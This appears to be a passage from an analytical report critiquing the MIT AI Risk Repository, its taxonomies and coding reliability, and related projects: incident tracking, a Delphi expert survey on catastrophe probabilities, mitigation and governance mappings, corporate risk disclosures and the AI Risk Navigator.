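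Organisations outside the Initiative have also drawn attention to the Repository or used it. The Paris Peace Forum listed it as a project for the 2025 AI Action Summit. *Naming the unseen*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommended it as a "meta-framework" for people confused by competing lists. McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository* summarised Version 4 for the law firm Burges Salmon, which had also covered earlier updates. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, lets visitors filter incidents by the Repository's categories, though the labels come from Simon Mylius, who now works for the Initiative.

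The most informative outside uses are in research, including several studies described below, because researchers who apply the categories to new material also test them. TechCrunch had asked in its article whether anyone would use the database and whether agreement on risks would lead to better regulation. People do use it, but none of these sources shows that it improved a law or a company decision.

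### Entries are not distinct risks

The figure of 1,725, like the original 777, counts mentions of risks rather than distinct risks. It depends on how finely each document divides its subject and how much of that detail the team records. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), from a group that audits AI systems, notes that AIR 2024, a taxonomy built from laws and company policies, lists 314 types of risk. The Repository apparently added AIR 2024 in its December 2024 update, but that update added only about 300 entries from 13 frameworks, so the team must have recorded AIR 2024 in less detail. If it had recorded every type, the total would be a few hundred higher with no change in the actual risks.

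In its defence, the team says it preserves what each source wrote and leaves interpretation to the user. That is reasonable for a reference database, where a duplicate wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. The approach works less well when Slattery and colleagues offer regulators "1,725 specific risk examples" to give meaning to vague legal terms, since 219 of the entries, or 13%, are not classified in the Domain Taxonomy.

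The number of subdomains is a better guide to how many kinds of risk the literature contains. The database more than doubled after the launch, but the team added only one subdomain. Either the first 43 documents already covered nearly every broad kind of risk, or coders put some risks in existing categories that deserved their own. The uncoded 13% may also include some risks that deserved their own category.

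### Frequency is not danger

The number of documents that mention a risk does not measure how likely or severe it is. The database has no estimates of either, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. A later project by the team collects expert ratings to supply them.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the Repository with two other sources. One was the AI Incident Database, which then had 869 incidents. The other was a set of model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o sort both into the Repository's seven domains. Their results look like this beside the Repository's 2026 shares:

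| Domain | Repository entries | Reported incidents | Risks in model cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 27% | 44% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 13% | 10% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 22% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 4% | under 2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 24% | 37% |

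Fraud and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, against 5% of the Repository's entries. Rao and colleagues concluded that researchers and developers have a blind spot for misuse and misinformation. The gap on misuse is large enough to support this for developers. The case is weaker for researchers, because every new deepfake scam can add an incident, while a framework may mention fraud only once and still cover it. 37% of the Repository's documents mention it.

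Incident counts are a poor measure of danger too. They come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a scam than a gradual rise in inequality. Rao and colleagues made this point themselves and described researchers' attention to slow, systemic harms as forward-looking. The comparison shows that the three sources differ greatly, but none can be used to correct the others.

Slattery and colleagues sometimes claim more than their data support. They write that the mapping reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable, but a count of mentions cannot show that a risk is manageable. They also recommend the domains as a structure for audits, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* calls the Repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it", because the database does not show how to measure any of the risks it lists. The paper adds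 that the Repository does not aim to do this. An auditor could use the domains to check a plan for gaps, but would need other tools to carry out the plan.

### Would other people sort the risks the same way?

One team member usually coded each entry and discussed difficult ones with the others. Slattery and colleagues admit that having two people extract and code everything would have reduced errors. They also say they have not formally tested whether outsiders can apply the taxonomies reliably. This matters because two companies that classify the same risk differently would still lack the common language the project offers.

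Rao and colleagues partly tested this by giving GPT-4o the definitions of the seven domains and asking it to classify the Repository's own entries. It chose the same domain as the team 83% of the time. Random guesses weighted by domain size would match about 17% of the time, so the definitions are evidently quite informative.

Many of the mismatches came from overlap between categories. One entry described someone using an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend. The team had put this under AI system safety, and GPT-4o put it under misuse. Both choices are defensible, so some disagreement would remain even with perfect coders.

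However, a language model is not a substitute for independent human coders, and the 83% applies only to domains. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which labelled 300 harms from news stories by hand and used GPT-4o for classification, also reported results only for the seven domains. Neither study gives a reliability figure for the 24 subdomains, where neighbouring categories are easier to confuse.

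### Causes that do not separate

Many AI harms require both a person and an AI system. For example, when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, both have made a mistake. Coders using the Causal Taxonomy must choose "Human", "AI" or "Other", and Slattery and colleagues concede that this simplifies risks that arise from interaction between people and AI.

The simplification does little harm for some risks. Sources attribute 81% of entries on fraud to humans and 90% of those on dangerous capabilities to AI. But half of the entries on people losing control over decisions fall under "Other", as do about a third of those on overreliance. "Other" also covers vaguely worded entries, so users cannot tell how many of these entries describe a shared cause. The scheme is least informative about human-computer interaction, where joint causes matter most. A separate level for "both" would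 help. An early draft of the taxonomy had one, for risks that came from the AI system and outside factors together.

The split between risks attributed to humans and risks attributed to AI becomes a bigger problem when people base policy on it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human risks through training requirements and the AI risks through technical standards. But the coding follows each author's wording, so the same biased hiring system can appear in either group, even though it needs the same remedy.

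*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) raised the related objection that the two taxonomies do not cleanly separate causes from effects. For example, domain 7, on AI system safety, failures and limitations, is listed among the harms, although a failure can also cause harm. The paper proposed separate taxonomies for harms and sources of risk. The same criticism applies to races between developers and to inadequate regulation, both in domain 6.

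The team can answer that it always described the Domain Taxonomy as covering both hazards and harms. That explains why the taxonomy mixes the two, but users still cannot read the domain shares as a breakdown of the harm AI might do. The team later added the paper to the Repository as a source, and it covers 20 subdomains, more than any other of the 74 documents.

### What the sources leave out

The team considered only documents in English. The Repository still includes Chinese work because Chinese institutions often publish in English. Five of the 20 most-cited documents have a first author at a Chinese institution, and Version 4 added a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. None of the 20 has a first author who worked in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Translation would help only if these regions have frameworks in other languages that the team missed, and nobody seems to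 have checked whether they do.

The team also excluded frameworks for a single industry, and advises people in narrow fields such as medical diagnostics to use specialised taxonomies. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) suggests that the gap extends beyond narrow fields to workplaces in general. It develops 15 categories of risk from AI agents in workplaces and checks for them in ten existing classifications, including the Repository. It concludes that such classifications were not designed for the organisational and operational risks that agents bring. Since the Repository collects risks that others have already put into a framework, it will always lag somewhat behind new technology. Slattery and colleagues also note that most frameworks concern language models and neglect agents.

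Almost all of the Repository's sources are also by experts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy from complaints on the discussion site Reddit and compared it with the Repository's subdomains. Reddit users complained a lot about security flaws, dependence on chatbots and floods of low-quality AI content. Their closest match for competition between developers was misleading hype from vendors, which the paper counted as partial coverage, and nothing matched AI welfare. The comparison checked which subdomains appear on Reddit. Checking for complaints that the Repository does not cover would show more about what the experts have missed.

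## Projects built on the Repository's categories

The Repository lists risks, but it doesn't estimate how severe they are or show which have happened or who is responding. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has started other projects on these questions. Most use the Repository's categories, though the one on ways to reduce risks has its own. Slattery helped plan or supervise several of them, but colleagues led them. Simon Mylius leads the work on incidents, and Saeri is the first author of the expert survey and the review of companies.

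### Incidents

The AI Incident Database covers technologies as different as self-driving cars and chatbots. Mylius told TIME that this makes it very hard to see patterns across the whole dataset. He developed the AI Incident Tracker to add some structure. He described the tracker as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (April 2025).

The tracker runs the reports on each incident through a language model, in a system operated by the company Arcola AI. The model assigns the incident to categories in the Causal and Domain Taxonomies. It also rates 13 types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of these types come from a harm taxonomy by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's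 developers added psychological harm, harm to knowledge, and child sexual exploitation.

If a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money, the model should record a human entity, intentional harm and post-deployment timing, and put the incident in subdomain 4.3 (fraud and targeted manipulation). It would then rate the father's financial loss and distress separately.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the current total at 1,600 incidents and says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the classifier. The harm taxonomy page, however, says that the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is planned. The first page may be out of date. But the second claim is hard to assess without the agreement rate, because if experts often disagree,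 a classifier could match their level of agreement and still make many mistakes.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of the tracker's reported incidents that involve fraud and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of reports. The share caused by unreliable performance fell. An increase in deepfake scams could lower that share even if AI systems failed as often as before.

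People submit reports voluntarily, so the trends also depend on what they notice and choose to report. The total depends heavily on how incidents are collected. *Move Fast and Mend Things* gives a figure of over 17,000 incidents for a monitor run by the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation) that uses language models to search international news. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up gradually, such as job losses across an industry.

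### The Delphi study

Many of the risks in the Repository have not happened yet, so incident records can't show how much those risks matter. The team therefore ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. Noetel wrote the first draft and did much of the analysis. Slattery is credited with work on the concept, investigation, methods and editing.

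The first round ran in September 2025. Experts rated the Repository's 24 subdomains and could explain their ratings. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous explanations, and could change their own ratings. The team repeated this in November. It pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. In all, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

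For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their current practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team didn't specify these efforts, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary standards.

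"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five risks remained above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These were the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

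| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

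The order within this table means little, because the severity scores are almost identical and the intervals overlap. The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, no more than 27% picked any one risk. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that question but only twentieth for severity.

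These probabilities should not be added up, because the categories overlap. A single AI-designed pandemic, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warned against combining the figures. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But if the categories here overlapped as much as possible, their combined probability could be as low as the highest single figure, 21.5%.

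### How far to trust the probabilities

The definition of a catastrophe combines very different events. Treating a million deaths as equal to $100 billion values a life at $100,000, far below the figures rich countries use to assess safety rules. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and note that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe therefore can't be read as the chance of a million deaths, because the study can't separate deaths from financial losses. Slow economic damage could also cross the financial threshold, which may help explain the high figures for inequality and environmental harm.

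The scale also has a gap. The team first set the financial threshold for the level above "severe" at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. But it left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level.

The 5% minimum is another reason for caution, because it applies even to subdomain 1.3, on AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, where a catastrophe by 2030 is hard to imagine after reasonable precautions. People who must spread 100 points over five boxes may be reluctant to leave the last one empty. A few very worried experts can also raise an average. If one in ten says 50% and the rest say zero, the average is 5%. And if AI experts are as bad at telling small probabilities apart as Noetel thought most people were, many of the lower figures in the study carry little information.

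The selection of the panel probably pushed the figures up too. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, and someone who has spent years on AI-designed weapons is likely to find them more alarming than most people do. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The team emailed people in its own database of experts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form for volunteers, and used professional networks. Of the 826 people it invited through the first two methods, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 members of the panel apparently came through the form and the networks.

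Many panellists are also listed as authors, and some of the paper's authors were already close to the project. Stephen Casper co-wrote the Repository paper, Ian Eisenberg and Madhu Srikumar provided testimonials for the Repository, and Greg Sadler is from Australians for AI Safety. They are a small part of the panel of 272, but the panel was not a random sample of people who understand AI.

Saeri and colleagues accept that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records. They say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That still allows a large disagreement, since a tenth of 21.5% is about 2%. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills around 800 million people. The Delphi study is good evidence that many specialists are seriously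 worried and expect precautions to help, but weak evidence for any particular percentage.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The authors say the bank had no influence on how the data were collected, analysed or reported, but reviewing the design could still have affected which questions were included. The bank also has an interest in the answers, because the experts rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors and assigned most of the responsibility to governments and AI developers, not to firms that use AI. There is no sign that the bank steered the results, and the data are public, so outsiders can check the analysis.

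### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for addressing it. They rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and companies that supply computing power or data as the least vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among industries, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

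Slattery took this as an argument for binding rules. He said in MIT Sloan's release that the people best placed to reduce the risks are not those most likely to suffer from them, and that competition gives companies and governments little reason to slow down or spend enough on safety. "This is why laws, treaties, and other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary," he said. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) includes the same remarks.

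He argues that AI safety is a collective-action problem. A company that delays a product to test it bears the full cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people, and its rivals may release their products anyway. A law that binds all the companies in a country removes this disadvantage at home, and a treaty could do the same between countries.

The study supports the premises better than the conclusion, so Slattery's "may" is appropriate. Experts described race pressures as a cause of the most severe risks and held governments responsible. But the team never asked the experts which laws or treaties would work, or what these would cost. Developers also have some reason to be careful, since the experts rated them as moderately to highly vulnerable themselves because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

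### Mitigations

In 2025 the team made a first list of actions that governments and companies can take to reduce AI risks. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes how the team extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents, much as it had collected risks for the Repository.

The team started with four documents and tried several ways of grouping what they proposed. One was to sort mitigations by the risk they address. More of them fitted a scheme based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure changes the technology or the organisation around it. The team tested the scheme on new documents and revised it over three rounds. The result has four categories and 23 subcategories, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* sets out in full:

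| Category | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 7 | Protecting whistleblowers; agreeing in advance when to pause deployment |
| Technical and security | 4 | Preventing theft of a model; removing hazardous knowledge from it |
| Operational processes | 6 | Testing by outside attackers; releasing a model in stages |
| Transparency and accountability | 6 | Publishing safety tests; letting users appeal decisions |

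The team could place 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%) in this scheme. The high share is unsurprising, because the team had adjusted the categories until those same documents fitted. It called the taxonomy preliminary and, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, planned to revise it after a systematic review that would include expert consultation.

Because the database sorts measures by type of action, somebody worried about fraud can't look up the measures against fraud and has to guess which of the 23 subcategories might help. The database also doesn't record whether the proposed measures work. In its guidance, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asks AI assistants that answer questions about its data to keep mitigation actions separate from evidence of their effectiveness.

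Outside researchers have begun to address both the scheme's scope and the missing evidence. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extended the taxonomy with categories drawn from responses to real AI incidents. This is useful because the taxonomy was drawn from frameworks, and the recommendations in them may differ from what organisations do after something goes wrong. But the fact that an organisation used a measure after an incident doesn't show that the measure worked.

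*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, used the 23 subcategories to sort countermeasures. It also recorded whether researchers had only proposed each measure, had designed or built it, or had evaluated it. The Initiative could add a similar label to its database so users could at least see which mitigations someone had tested.

### Laws and other governance documents

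The team has also worked with CSET to look at which risks governments address. CSET's AGORA archive collects laws, regulations, standards and other documents on AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) presented a pilot that used language models to sort more than 950 of these documents by the risks, industries and groups they cover. By April 2026, the project covered over 1,000 documents and also recorded their legal status and the stages of an AI system's life that they address (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

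CSET reported that before the pilot, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. That is a small test for an archive that mixes long acts of parliament with brief technical standards. The archive also contains more American documents than others, so a risk that looks neglected in it may be covered by many rules elsewhere. And a document counted as covering a risk may do little about it, since a non-binding strategy that discusses bias counts as covering bias, just as a law against biased hiring systems does.

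### What companies acknowledge

The most recent of these projects, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), uses the same categories to study 200 large companies: the 100 largest in the world by market value, and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find statements acknowledging any of the 24 risks, and people checked its results. Slattery is credited for the concept, editing and funding. Commonwealth Bank also paid for this study, and some of the Initiative's other funders are among the companies the study examined.

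Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%) and fraud (29%). None acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics, which were both among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study. Across all the risks, there was no clear relationship between how severe experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it.

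Companies may have innocent reasons for some of these omissions. They use annual reports to tell investors what could hurt the company, and a company that gains power through AI has no reason to list this as a danger to itself. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it. Of the top 100, 71 reported some kind of mitigation but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three described precautions without acknowledging any risk.

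The results for AI developers are harder to excuse. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals). Misalignment is a fault in the product they make, and the Delphi panel considered such companies highly responsible for preventing it. However, the sample includes only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out several leading developers.

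Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others that match their industry and role, and to say which mitigations address each one. They cite emissions reporting as a precedent. After Britain made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar European firms. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because written descriptions of a risk such as misalignment are much harder to compare than tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a company could satisfy an AI reporting rule with standard wording from its lawyers.

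### The Navigator

Until 2026, comparing these datasets meant opening each one separately. Spencer Michaels, a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, built the AI Risk Navigator to bring them together, with Slattery and Saeri as his mentors. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) announced the first version in April. A user picks one of the 24 subdomains and sees the relevant risk entries, incidents and governance documents on one page.

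This makes it easy to find, for example, a risk that researchers discuss often but that rarely appears in incident reports. It doesn't explain the difference, and Michaels and colleagues say they leave readers to draw the connections. Some differences will come from the coding, because each incident is assigned only one risk domain even if it involves several. Michaels was also exploring a way to link the risk and mitigation taxonomies, so that a user who looks up fraud could go straight to the measures proposed against it.
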